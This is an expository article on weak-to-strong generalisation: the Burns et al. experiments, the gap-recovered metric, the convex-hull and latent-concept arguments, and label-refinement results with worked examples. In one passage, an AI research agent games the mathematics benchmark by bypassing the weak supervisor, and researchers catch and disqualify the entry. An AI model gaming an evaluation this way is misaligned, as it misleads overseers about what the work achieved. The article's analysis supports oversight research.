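# Pre-training and latent knowledge in weak-to-strong generalisation

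## What weak-to-strong generalisation is, and what the question asks

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs in machine learning when a capable model, trained on labels from a less capable one, becomes more accurate than the model that labelled its data. Researchers call the less capable model the weak supervisor, or the teacher, and the more capable one the strong student. The result is surprising because training pushes the student to agree with the supervisor, mistakes included, and a student that fitted its labels perfectly would be exactly as accurate as its supervisor. One explanation is that the student had already learned the relevant concepts during pre-training, and training on the weak labels only taught it which ones to use. Researchers disagree about whether that earlier learning is necessary.

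Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not readily follow instructions. In fine-tuning, developers train the same weights further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with correct answers, or pairs of replies marked to show which one people preferred.

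Fine-tuning of this kind needs someone who can tell good behaviour from bad. That becomes a problem once a model can do things its human raters cannot follow, such as writing a million lines of intricate code. Nobody can yet experiment with supervising a broadly superhuman model, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed a substitute experiment in which a small model takes the place of the human and a large model takes the place of the superhuman system.

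### The experiment

The OpenAI team used tasks with known correct answers. For the language tasks, they split each dataset in half and fine-tuned a small pre-trained model, the weak supervisor, on one half with correct labels. The supervisor then labelled the other half, and the team fine-tuned a large pre-trained model on those labels without correcting for the supervisor's errors, which is called naive fine-tuning. Finally, they fine-tuned the same large pre-trained model on correct labels. Its accuracy after this training, called the strong ceiling, is an estimate of how well it can do the task when the labels are right. All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest.

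To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong ceiling 90%, the student has gained 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered is 0.5. The measure is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. Because the measure is a ratio, a five-point gain gives 0.5 when the gap is ten points but 0.125 when the gap is forty.

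In 2023 students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of sizes, but the margins varied widely. On 22 language tasks, covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects, naive fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than half of it with the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best next move, recovery could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it fell towards zero with the smallest supervisors and got worse as the student grew. Results were poorest in reward modelling, the task of predicting which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20%.

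Burns and colleagues improved the student's results on the language tasks by adding a term to the training objective that reinforced its confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, using a series of models of intermediate size, each labelling data for the next, worked better. Neither method worked in all three settings.

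Researchers still use this set-up, and scores have risen considerably. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied it to two small open models and a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When one of their top-performing methods was tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

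The same project exposed a limit of performance gap recovered as a measure. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, and it had the strong model pick that answer without consulting the weak supervisor. The researchers caught and disqualified the entry. A high score shows that the student's answers were good but not where they came from, so the measure cannot by itself establish whether the student relied on prior knowledge.

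### Eliciting what is already there

Burns and colleagues explained their result by arguing that a pre-trained model should already have good internal representations of the tasks people care about. If it can generate complicated code, for example, it should also know in some sense whether the code does what the user asked. On this view, the supervisor's labels need only "elicit what the strong model already knows". Elicitation here means getting a model to use an ability it already has rather than teaching it a new one. A model's latent knowledge is what it has learned but does not show without further training or prompting.

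The answer matters for supervising models more capable than people. If weak supervision works by eliciting what a model already knows, human labels only need to be correct often enough to pick out the intended concept. The model can then use its own knowledge on the hardest cases, even where the labels are wrong. But flawed labels cannot elicit relevant knowledge that the model never learned. If instead a large network can learn to avoid its supervisor's errors without pre-training, success depends on the pattern of those errors, the size of the network and when training stops.

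The 2023 experiments may make elicitation look easier than it will be. Burns and colleagues pointed out that the pre-training text probably contained material close to many of their test questions. It also included chess games, though only those with players rated 1800 or higher on the Elo scale. A superhuman model's most advanced abilities may have no such written precedent. In one check outside language, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised vision models pre-trained on images without labels. These students still outperformed AlexNet by a wide margin. That rules out memory of the labels as the explanation, but leaves open how much the students relied on visual features they had already learned.

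### Four things "already knows" can mean

The argument depends heavily on the word "knows", and authors in this field use it, or a similar term, for at least four different conditions.

In the most demanding sense, a model knows a task if it can produce the behaviour when prompted. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven language tasks by giving models either a bare question or a question preceded by five worked examples. Most of the models did poorly, but the largest knew many of the tasks in this sense, since five correctly labelled examples brought them close to the performance of full fine-tuning. Students of almost every size had beaten their supervisors, including sizes at which prompting worked badly. A student therefore does not seem to need prompted ability to beat its supervisor, although a better prompt might have drawn more out of the smaller models. Particular methods can still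 depend on prompted ability. The second-best method produced by Wen and colleagues' agents relied on the strong model's answers before fine-tuning. It recovered 0.75 of the performance gap in mathematics but made performance worse in coding, where those answers were much weaker.

A model can fail the prompting test and still represent the concept internally. Researchers test for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). If the probe can separate true from false answers, the concept is linearly readable. Burns and colleagues trained probes with correct labels and got 72% on average, against 82% for full fine-tuning with correct labels and 50% for guessing. The probes thus achieved about two-thirds of the fine-tuned model's margin over chance. Because a probe needs correct labels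 to find the right weighted sum, its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Knowledge in this sense does seem to be related to weak-to-strong generalisation. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that linear readability predicted a student's success better than the student's pre-training loss did.

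Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, need less than that. They represent each prompt and reply as a point in a space of d dimensions, and assume that the quality of the reply on a given task depends only on its position along one direction in that space. In their model, pre-training has found a much smaller subspace, of s dimensions, that contains the direction, but has not found the direction itself. The number of training examples the strong model needs then grows roughly as s to the power 3/2. If d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Without the subspace, any method needs at least on the order of d examples, or 10,000. The proof also assumes that the strong model generates its own training inputs and that nearly all of them fall within the subspace. This case is hard to classify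 as either eliciting or teaching, because pre-training supplied the subspace but the model still had to learn the direction from the weak labels.

The weakest condition is capacity alone, where the network is large enough to represent the concept but has learned nothing about it. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The student's only advantage over the teacher is that it is wider. For one family of target functions, and under a simplifying assumption about the random features, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. *Transcendence* (2024) offers a less abstract case, in which chess-playing transformers trained only on games by human players up to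 a rating cap can outplay those players.

Capacity alone seems too weak to count as knowledge. A wide enough network has the capacity for a vast range of functions it has never learned, so if capacity counted, the claim that a student needs prior knowledge would be true but almost uninformative. The dispute is whether one of the other conditions (a behaviour the student can already produce on request, a concept that can be read from its internal representations, or a narrowed search) must hold before training on the weak labels begins.

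### Two standards of success

Researchers also differ over what a student has to beat. Burns and colleagues compare it with its supervisor. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, argue that this test is too easy, and that weak-to-strong generalisation has occurred only if the student also outperforms the same strong model without weak supervision.

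The earlier example shows how much the two standards can differ. The supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong ceiling 90%, for a performance gap recovered of 0.5. If the strong model already scored 80% before anyone trained it on weak labels, then the student beat its supervisor by 15 points but lost five points in training. The formula leaves out the strong model's starting score, so it doesn't reflect this loss. By the same formula, the untrained​ model would get (80 − 60) / (90 − 60), or about 0.67, so the developers would have done better not to train it on the weak labels.

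Somerstep and colleagues saw losses of this kind in practice. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on solutions to mathematical problems written by three small open models. On both of the datasets they used, and with every one of the three supervisors, naive fine-tuning failed their test, and it often left GPT-3.5-Turbo substantially worse at mathematics than before. (How much of such a loss comes from copying the supervisor's errors is a separate matter, with its own measurements.)

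The stricter standard suits some experiments better than others. GPT-3.5-Turbo was a finished chat model that already scored respectably in mathematics before the experiment. The students in the 2023 work were base models, many of which could not do the task on request, so beating their starting point would often have meant little. Burns and colleagues did make a partial comparison on seven tasks. For the largest students, a prompt with five weakly labelled examples matched or beat naive fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with the added confidence term generally did better than either. Whether the standard is suitable also depends on what is measured. When Somerstep and colleagues had weak models teach a strong one to talk like a pirate, they used the unchanged strong model as the benchmark for accuracy, but expected it to score poorly on style because it had not been trained to talk that way.

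If a pre-trained student beats its supervisor but falls below its own starting point, its lead must come from what it had learned before, because training on the weak labels made it worse. A network with random starting weights performs at about chance before training, so almost any learning will meet the stricter standard of improving on its starting point. For students without pre-training, beating the supervisor is therefore the informative test.

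Researchers take two main positions on that test. Yao and colleagues hold that pre-training is essential, at least for language models, because a strong model that starts from random weights cannot pick out the signal it needs to outperform its supervisor. Results like Oliveira and Paquette's support the opposing position, that a student with greater capacity and a suitable training procedure can outperform its supervisor without having learned anything beforehand.

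## The convex-hull argument for prior knowledge

Somerstep and colleagues make one of the most explicit arguments that a strong student relies on what it learned in pre-training. They treat the pre-trained model as a collection of behaviours, each of which it produces some of the time, and suppose that the behaviour the developers want is already in the collection. The weak labels then only have to indicate which one it is. Formally, they assume that the wanted behaviour lies in the convex hull of the existing ones, which means it is a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that sum to one.

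### The base model, the target and the supervisor

The argument uses a very simplified language model. A query is a list of d numbers, x, each drawn at random between −1 and 1, and a reply is a single number, y. The base model contains K latent concepts, which are unobserved variables that determine which of its learned behaviours the model produces. Here each concept k is a linear function with its own vector of d coefficients, β_k, and the reply under that concept is the weighted sum β_k·x plus random noise.

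For each query, the base model uses concept k with probability α_k. Its users see the reply but not the concept behind it. Averaged over many replies, the base model behaves like the single vector

b = α₁β₁ + α₂β₂ + … + α_Kβ_K

Somerstep and colleagues illustrate the set-up with developers who want a strong model to talk like a pirate. The concepts are the personas the model can adopt, and the weights α are how often it adopts each one without being asked. An ordinary assistant rarely talks like a pirate, so that persona has a small weight.

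The target, t, is one of the concepts on its own. In the example, t is the strong model with all its weight on the pirate persona, so it talks like a pirate and gets its facts right as often as the strong model normally does. The developers have no examples of this behaviour to train on.

They have a weaker model that already answers in pirate speech but has less knowledge. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the small open model Falcon 7B replied in pirate speech that it was John Wayne. The correct answer is Paul Newman. The theory represents a supervisor like this by a vector w, a distorted version of t. The supervisor's errors are systematic, meaning that they follow a pattern the student could learn. Somerstep and colleagues also consider a noisy supervisor, whose labels are correct on average but vary more from one reply to the next.

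They then assume that the concept vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and every pair is at right angles. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For vectors of length one, it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. They also assume that the supervisor has an inner product between 0 and 1 with the target, and 0 with every other concept. So the supervisor may imitate a pirate poorly, but its mistakes do not resemble any other persona that the strong model knows.

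Experiments give some support to the idea that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, might act like a mixture of linear functions. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on data generated by 5 or 20 linear functions. Each prompt held up to 60 worked examples from one of the functions, and the transformer had to predict the next answer. Its predictions were close to those of the best possible method, which averages the functions and gives more weight to those that fit the examples better. They also proved that a transformer can carry out this averaging exactly. But their transformers were trained on data from such a mixture, so the results show what the architecture can do, not whether a model trained on ordinary text is organised this way.

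### Why naive fine-tuning keeps some of the error

If the supervisor's errors are purely random, the student does not need the base model's concepts. It can fit a line through the labels, and the errors cancel out as the number of labels grows. If the noise quadruples the variance of the labels, the student needs about four times as many to reach the same accuracy, but even a student with no prior knowledge would reach it with enough labels. In this model, then, any need for prior knowledge must come from systematic error.

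With a biased supervisor, more labels only bring the student closer to w. Somerstep and colleagues model naive fine-tuning as fitting the weak labels with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty reflects that fine-tuning is usually short and changes the model only so much. Their definition subtracts the penalty, which is a misprint because it would reward the student for moving away. The proof adds it, as the argument requires.

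With plenty of labels, the trained student is a compromise between the supervisor and the base model:

student = g·w + (1 − g)·b

The number g is between 0 and 1, and it gets smaller as the penalty gets stronger. The student's error can be measured as the squared distance between its vector and the target. (The average squared error of its predictions is a third of that, because of how the queries are drawn, so all the comparisons below hold for either measure.) Multiplying out the square gives

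error = g²·|w − t|² + (1 − g)²·|b − t|² + 2g(1 − g)·(w − t)·(b − t)

The first two terms are the supervisor's error and the base model's error, each scaled down. The last depends on whether the two errors point in similar directions. Write c for the inner product of supervisor and target, and α for the weight that the base model gives the target concept. Under the assumptions above, w·b = αc, w·t = c, b·t = α and t·t = 1, so

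(w − t)·(b − t) = αc − c − α + 1 = (1 − α)(1 − c)

This is never negative, because neither α nor c is greater than 1. For an average of two wrong vectors to be exactly right, their errors must point in opposite directions, so that one cancels the other. Here the errors are at right angles at best. Unless the supervisor or the base model is already perfect, no value of g brings the error to zero, and neither does any number of weak labels. This is the content of Proposition 3.2 in the paper. (The printed version leaves out the factor of 2 in the last term. That makes the lower bound a little weaker than it could be, but it is still correct.)

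The pirate example gives some intuition for this. The supervisor makes factual errors about films, while the base model speaks plainly when it should talk like a pirate. A compromise between them makes somewhat fewer factual errors than the supervisor and talks somewhat less like a pirate, but the base model's plain speech does not cancel the supervisor's error about John Wayne.

Suppose there are two concepts, pirate and plain assistant, and the target is pirate. The base model gives pirate a weight of 0.2 and plain assistant a weight of 0.8. The supervisor's vector has length one and an inner product of 0.8 with the target. The supervisor's squared error is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the base model's is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The inner product of their error vectors is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The best weighted average of the two puts about 82% of the weight on the supervisor and has a squared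 error of about 0.36.

So the student beats its supervisor by about a tenth and is far better than the base model. It also meets the stricter standard from the previous section, since training has improved on the strong model's starting point. The objection to naive fine-tuning in this setup is that its error stops falling at 0.36, although the strong model already contains a function with zero error.

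Very little of that small gain comes from the student's prior knowledge. If we keep the penalty but replace the base model with a vector of zeros, which stands in for a network that has learned nothing, the student becomes a scaled-down copy of the supervisor. At the best scale, 0.8, its error is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which matches the error of the student that knew how to talk like a pirate to two decimal places. Scaling down helps because part of the supervisor's vector is unrelated to the target, and a scaled-down student copies less of that part. When a student beats its supervisor by a small margin, scaling down alone may therefore explain the gain.

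*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to concepts that are not linear functions. It sets a demanding standard, that the student's error should shrink to zero as data accumulates. Naive fine-tuning fails to meet this standard because, as before, both of its sources are biased. Naive fine-tuning fares better in other theories because they make different assumptions about the student and the supervisor's errors.

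### Projecting the weak labels onto the hull

Somerstep and colleagues next ask what a student could achieve if it made full use of the concepts in the base model. Suppose it could list each concept's answers to all n training queries. Each list is a point in n-dimensional space, and the convex hull of these K points contains every set of answers that some mixture of the concepts would give. The weak labels are another point in the same space, usually outside the hull. The procedure projects them onto the hull, replacing them with the nearest point in it, and trains the student on the result.

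Proposition 3.4 says that if the target's answers lie in the hull, this removes most of the error in the labels. The proof is short. Call the correct answers μ, the weak labels μ + ε and the projected labels ŷ. Because ŷ is the nearest point in the hull to the weak labels, the line from ŷ to the weak labels makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from ŷ to any other point of the hull. The correct answers are such a point, by assumption. Writing this out gives

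|ŷ − μ|² ≤ ε·(ŷ − μ)

Dividing both sides by |ŷ − μ| shows that the remaining error is no larger than the component of ε in the direction from μ to ŷ. Both points are in the hull, so the projection removes any error that doesn't look like a move from the correct answers towards some other mixture of known concepts.

The projection removes nearly all random error. A hull with K corners extends in at most K − 1 dimensions, while random errors spread evenly over all n dimensions, one for each label. *Sharp oracle inequalities for Least Squares estimators in shape restricted regression* (2015) gives the general rule that the share of noise surviving such a projection is at most the hull's dimension divided by n. With 10 concepts and 1,000 labels, the projected labels keep at most 9/1,000 of the noise. A student without prior knowledge could also remove random errors, but it would need many more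 labels.

Systematic errors are a harder test for projection. In the worked example, the hull is the line segment between the pirate and the plain assistant. The point on it nearest to the supervisor is nine-tenths pirate and one-tenth plain assistant, and its error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Projection therefore removes 95% of the supervisor's error, compared with about 11% for the best naive fine-tuning. Adding more concepts does little harm as long as the supervisor's mistakes do not resemble any of them, because the error stays below (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 however many there are.

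Without that proviso, the reduction in error can be small. Suppose the supervisor's mistakes resemble the other concept, so that w = 0.8 × pirate + 0.6 × plain assistant. Its error is still 0.4, but the nearest point of the hull is now 60% pirate and 40% plain assistant, with an error of 0.32. Projection cannot correct a mistake that looks like a different mixture of things the model knows. Somerstep and colleagues state that the remaining error is much smaller than the original, but they prove only the inequality above. The large reduction depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes, as well as on the target being in the hull.

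The assumption that concepts are at right angles matters less. It also fits the pirate example poorly, since a pirate and a plain assistant with the same knowledge would give the same facts in different words. Suppose instead that each concept is half facts and half style, the two personas share their facts, and the supervisor has the right style but distorted facts, with an error of 0.4 as before. Moving along the hull now changes only the style, and the supervisor's mistakes are only about facts, so projection removes the whole error. The best naive fine-tuning still has an error of about 0.25. In their later work, Somerstep and colleagues replace right angles with a weaker condition, linear independence, which means that no concept is a weighted sum of the others. This is enough to determine the concepts from data.

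Nobody could carry out this projection on a real language model, because the model's concepts are not available as a list. Somerstep and colleagues present it as an analogy for label refinement, in which the strong model rewrites the weak labels and then trains on the new ones. Since the strong model writes the new labels, they come from its own mixture of behaviours and must lie in the hull.

### When the target is outside the hull

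The same procedure fails if the strong model lacks the concept. Suppose the two known concepts stay the same, but the target is a third vector at right angles to both, such as the voice of a character absent from the model's training data. The nearest point in the hull is then the even mixture of the two known concepts, whose error is 0.5² + 0.5² + 1² = 1.5. The supervisor's error is still 0.4, so a student restricted to its own concepts would have almost four times the error of one that copied its supervisor exactly. With a hundred known concepts instead of two, the nearest point would still have an error of 1.01.

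Between these extremes, the benefit declines gradually. *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* (2017) gives a general bound on the expected error of projecting noisy data onto a convex set that may not contain the truth. The error is at most the squared distance from the truth to any chosen point of the set, plus a term for the noise that remains at that point. A target just outside the hull therefore adds only a little error. The table shows the worked example as the target moves away from the nearest known concept. In every row, the supervisor has an inner product of 0.8 with the target, and its mistakes resemble neither known concept.

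| Inner product of the target with the nearest known concept | Supervisor's error | Error after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the target is a known concept) | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 0 (the target is unrelated to both concepts) | 0.40 | 1.50 |

Projection stops helping at an inner product of about 0.8, which is also the supervisor's inner product with the target. In this example, a student should rely on its own concepts if one of them is closer to the target than the supervisor is, and otherwise on the labels. Developers supervising a model more capable than themselves would find this rule hard to apply, because they could not measure either distance without knowing the target.

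Naive fine-tuning is much less sensitive to the missing concept. With the target at right angles to both known concepts, the best compromise between supervisor and base model has an error of about 0.38, compared with 0.36 when the pirate was one of the model's own personas. The student still beats its supervisor slightly. So within this model, if a naively fine-tuned student only just beats its supervisor, that is no evidence that it already had the concept, though an error close to zero would be.

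### Whether the hull condition is necessary

Yao and colleagues read the hull assumption as a requirement. On their account, the target "must reside" in the hull, so the model must have the relevant knowledge before weak supervision begins. Otherwise, they say, Propositions 3.2 and 3.4 show that naive fine-tuning only teaches the student to imitate its supervisor's errors.

The two propositions don't establish that. In Proposition 3.2, the base model already has the target among its concepts and naive fine-tuning still falls short, so the result cannot show what happens when the concept is missing. Proposition 3.4 shows that projection works if the target is in the hull, but it doesn't cover targets outside. The example with an error of 1.5 shows that this procedure can fail without the hull condition, but a different procedure might still succeed.

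Somerstep and colleagues are more careful. They say that the hull assumption is sufficient for improving on the weak labels, and that the problem is intractable without "some structure" connecting the base model to the target. They prove the first claim, subject to the reservation about the supervisor's mistakes. They argue for the second but don't show that the structure has to be a convex hull.

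Some structure is needed because the labels alone cannot show which parts of them are mistakes. Developers who want t but have a biased supervisor, w, would produce exactly the same labels as developers who want w and have a perfect supervisor. A student with only the labels could not tell the two situations apart, so any method that gave the right answer in one would give the wrong answer in the other.

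*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes impossibility results for a related problem, in which a learner has correct labels for one kind of data and must make predictions about another kind with no labels. Learning can fail unless the two kinds of data are similar and a single rule works well on both. These results support the general point that a source of knowledge helps only if it has some connection to the target, but they do not show that the connection must involve the convex hull.

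A student can improve on its supervisor even with weaker knowledge than the hull. Suppose the student knows only the plane in which its two concepts lie, and treats every direction in that plane as equally plausible. Let the target be the difference between the two concepts, scaled to length one. This target is in the plane but well outside the hull, since a convex hull does not allow negative weights. The supervisor again has an inner product of 0.8 with the target, and the rest of its vector points out of the plane. Projecting the supervisor onto the hull gives an error of about 0.59, worse than the supervisor's own 0.4, but projecting it onto the whole plane gives 0.04. The student therefore removes nine-tenths of the supervisor's error, even though no mixture of its existing behaviours could produce the target.

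The subspace that Awano and Suzuki assume is prior knowledge of this weaker kind, and it is enough for their student to learn the target direction from weak labels. Unlike in the plane example, the student is guaranteed to match the target direction only to within an error that depends partly on the supervisor's own, so the theorem does not show that the student ends up much closer to that direction than its supervisor. These results count against the hull as a requirement, but they leave open whether a student needs pre-training, because the weaker assumption is still a form of prior knowledge.

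The argument for some structure also leaves that open, because structure can come from elsewhere. The student that started from zero had no concepts, only a penalty that kept its answers small, and its error was 0.36, compared with its supervisor's 0.4. A student given the plane had an error of 0.04, and one given the concepts themselves had an error of 0.02. In this simple model, a student can beat a biased supervisor without prior knowledge, but the large improvements come from information about where the target lies.

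## Latent concept shift: inferring the intended behaviour from flawed examples

Developers would need a list of the strong model's concepts to project the weak labels onto the hull, and nobody has one. Label refinement doesn't require this list. Developers put some of the supervisor's flawed answers in the strong model's prompt, collect the model's answers to further questions, and train it on those answers instead of the weak labels. The method works only if the strong model can infer from partly wrong examples what kind of answer the developers want.

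### In-context learning as a choice between concepts

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in their prompt, with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 predicts "Polish" as the most likely next word. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 to learn from examples, and ordinary text rarely contains sequences of sentences like these.

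Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that every training document has a latent concept. A short biography, for example, usually moves from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the document's concept from the earlier sentences. When the prompt contains examples, the same inference leads the model to the concept they share. In symbols,

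P(reply | prompt) = Σ P(reply | query, concept) × P(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the concepts. With no examples in the prompt, the probability of a concept is its prior, which reflects how common it was in training. Each example then multiplies the concept's weight by the probability that the concept would have produced that example. This is Bayes' rule, and the resulting probabilities are called the posterior.

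Xie and colleagues prove that this inference can succeed even though prompts look unlike training documents. After n examples, the weight of a rival concept relative to the true one is roughly exp(n·r), where r is the average log ratio of each example's probability under the rival to its probability under the true concept. If r is negative for every rival, their weights shrink to zero as n grows, and the model predicts as well as if it knew the true concept. r is negative when the evidence for the true concept within each example outweighs the noise from the unnatural jumps between examples. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding jumps.

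The proof assumes that the training data includes the true concept. To test what happens when it doesn't, Xie and colleagues trained small transformers on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but in-context learning failed when the examples came from five new concepts or when the training data contained only one concept.

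Large models are less restricted than this. In a post on the theory, the Stanford AI Lab describes an experiment in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, a task it is unlikely to have seen in training. The lab suggests that a model might combine general operations it already knows, such as swapping labels. That would reconcile the result with the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because few tasks are clearly new if any combination of known operations counts as known.

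Evidence that in-context learning tolerates bad labels is more encouraging for weak supervision. According to the Stanford AI Lab, Min and colleagues tested 12 models on 26 datasets and found that accuracy barely fell when they replaced the correct answers in the prompt with random ones. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences lowered accuracy by up to 16 percentage points more. On the Bayesian account, the questions, the format and the range of possible answers are all evidence about the concept, so a model can often identify the task even when the answers are random.

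Real models probably follow Bayes' rule only loosely. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which requires that a learner's predictions not drift, on average, when it is fed samples of its own predictions. Label refinement can still work if the model deviates somewhat from Bayes' rule, because the model needs to settle on the right concept but doesn't need to give every concept exactly the right probability. The rates below, however, do depend on Bayes' rule.

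### Relabelling the data

Somerstep and colleagues turn this inference into a training method. The supervisor answers a set of questions, and the developers set aside a few of its answers as examples. For each remaining question, they prompt the strong model with the examples and then the question, and keep its reply as the new label. They then fine-tune the strong model on the new labels, without the examples in the prompt. Given several of Falcon 7B's pirate answers and then the question about Billy the Kid, GPT-3.5-Turbo copied the pirate speech from the examples but used its own knowledge to answer correctly that Paul Newman played him.

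The two-concept example from the previous section shows how fast the inference can work. There, the strong model has a prior of 0.2 on pirate and 0.8 on plain assistant, and the supervisor resembles only pirate, with an inner product of 0.8. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the strong model treats the examples as independent and gives each concept k a weight proportional to

α_k × exp(−Σ (y′ − β_k·x)²)

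where the sum runs over the weakly labelled examples in the prompt. A concept loses weight according to how badly it predicts the supervisor's answers. (Leaving the noise variance out of the exponent amounts to setting it to ½.)

The supervisor's squared distance is 0.4 from pirate and 2 from plain assistant. Dividing by three, as before, converts these into average squared errors per answer. They differ by (2 − 0.4)/3, or about 0.53, so an average example multiplies the odds on pirate by e^0.53, or about 1.7. The odds start at 1 to 4. With average evidence, they reach 3.6 to 1 after five examples (a probability of about 78%) and 52 to 1 after ten (about 98%).

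A student trained on labels from this mixture would have a squared error of about 0.09 with five examples in the prompt and less than 0.001 with ten. The error was 0.36 for the best naive fine-tuning and 0.02 for projection onto the hull. Inference can do better than projection because it assumes that all the examples share one concept. Projection finds the nearest mixture, which was nine-tenths pirate, whereas the posterior moves towards pirate alone.

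Theorem 4.3 in the paper covers any number of concepts. With m weak examples in the prompt and n relabelled questions, the student's error is at most a constant times

dσ²/n + Σ (α_k / α_target) × exp(−mρ)

where the sum runs over all concepts except the target. The term dσ²/n is the usual cost of estimating d coefficients from n labels with noise variance σ². The rest comes from labels that the strong model produces under the wrong concept, and more relabelled questions do not reduce it. More examples in the prompt do, at a rate ρ that depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor is biased and has an inner product of c with the target, ρ = c²/36σ². If it is unbiased but adds noise with variance τ², ρ = 1/16(σ² + τ²).

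The strong model's prior knowledge enters through α_target. If the target concept becomes ten times rarer, the ratio in the sum grows tenfold, but a fixed number of extra examples makes up for it because the other factor shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. If α_target is zero, no number of examples is enough, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero.

The theorem is much more pessimistic than the direct calculation. In the two-concept example ρ is about 0.036, so the wrong-concept term takes about 100 examples to fall to 0.1, although the probability of the wrong concept reaches 0.1 after about seven. The theorem also implies that halving c quadruples the number of examples needed, where the direct calculation only doubles it. (The constants 36 and 16 are unreliable in any case, because the proof puts too tight a limit on how much the evidence can vary between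 examples. The exponential decline does not depend on them.)

### Experiments with pirates, mathematics and analogies

Somerstep and colleagues tested refinement with four open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters as supervisors, and with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini as students. In the persona task, the supervisors were told to talk like a pirate while answering 100 general questions. The students never received that instruction, so they could learn the persona only from the labels. For refinement, the prompt contained five of the supervisor's answers. GPT-4o then graded the trained students on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 100 from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. It scored content and pirate style separately, each from 1 to 10.

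Naive fine-tuning taught the persona but lowered content scores well below the unchanged model's, and they fell further with worse supervisors. For example, when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", GPT-3.5-Turbo originally gave a list. After naive fine-tuning on Falcon's answers, it said in pirate speech that it would help but gave no rhymes. Students trained on refined labels had content scores close to or above the unchanged model's.

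For GPT-4o-mini, Somerstep and colleagues also compared refinement with two methods based on the 2023 work. In bootstrapping, the supervisor trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o-mini. They could not add OpenAI's confidence term without access to the model's weights, so they instead gave every training question two answers, one from the supervisor and one from the strong model. The table shows scores averaged over the four supervisors.

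| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Weak and strong answers together | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Refinement is the only one of the three methods that did reasonably well on both scores. Bootstrapping transferred the supervisors' errors along with the style, and adding the strong model's own answers protected the content but mostly lost the pirate style. Refinement also lost some style on AlpacaEval, where it scored 5.7 against 7.0 for bootstrapping. Style scores improved in a variant where the strong model first described the supervisor's style in one sentence and then answered in that style.

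Similarly, students in the explanation task learned from their supervisors to explain science through analogies without losing accuracy. In both tasks, the desired behaviour is a way of speaking, which is easy to separate from factual knowledge. The mathematics task is a harder test because the developers want better answers, not a different style. The supervisors had first trained on correct solutions, and the refinement prompts contained three worked examples for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and two for the harder MATH dataset.

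Refinement made GPT-3.5-Turbo better at mathematics than it was before training, a stricter standard that naive fine-tuning had failed to meet. GPT-4o-mini gained little. It is unclear how much the weak examples contributed to either result, because Somerstep and colleagues did not test a student trained on its own solutions with no weak examples in the prompt. Such a student might also have improved, despite learning nothing from the supervisor.

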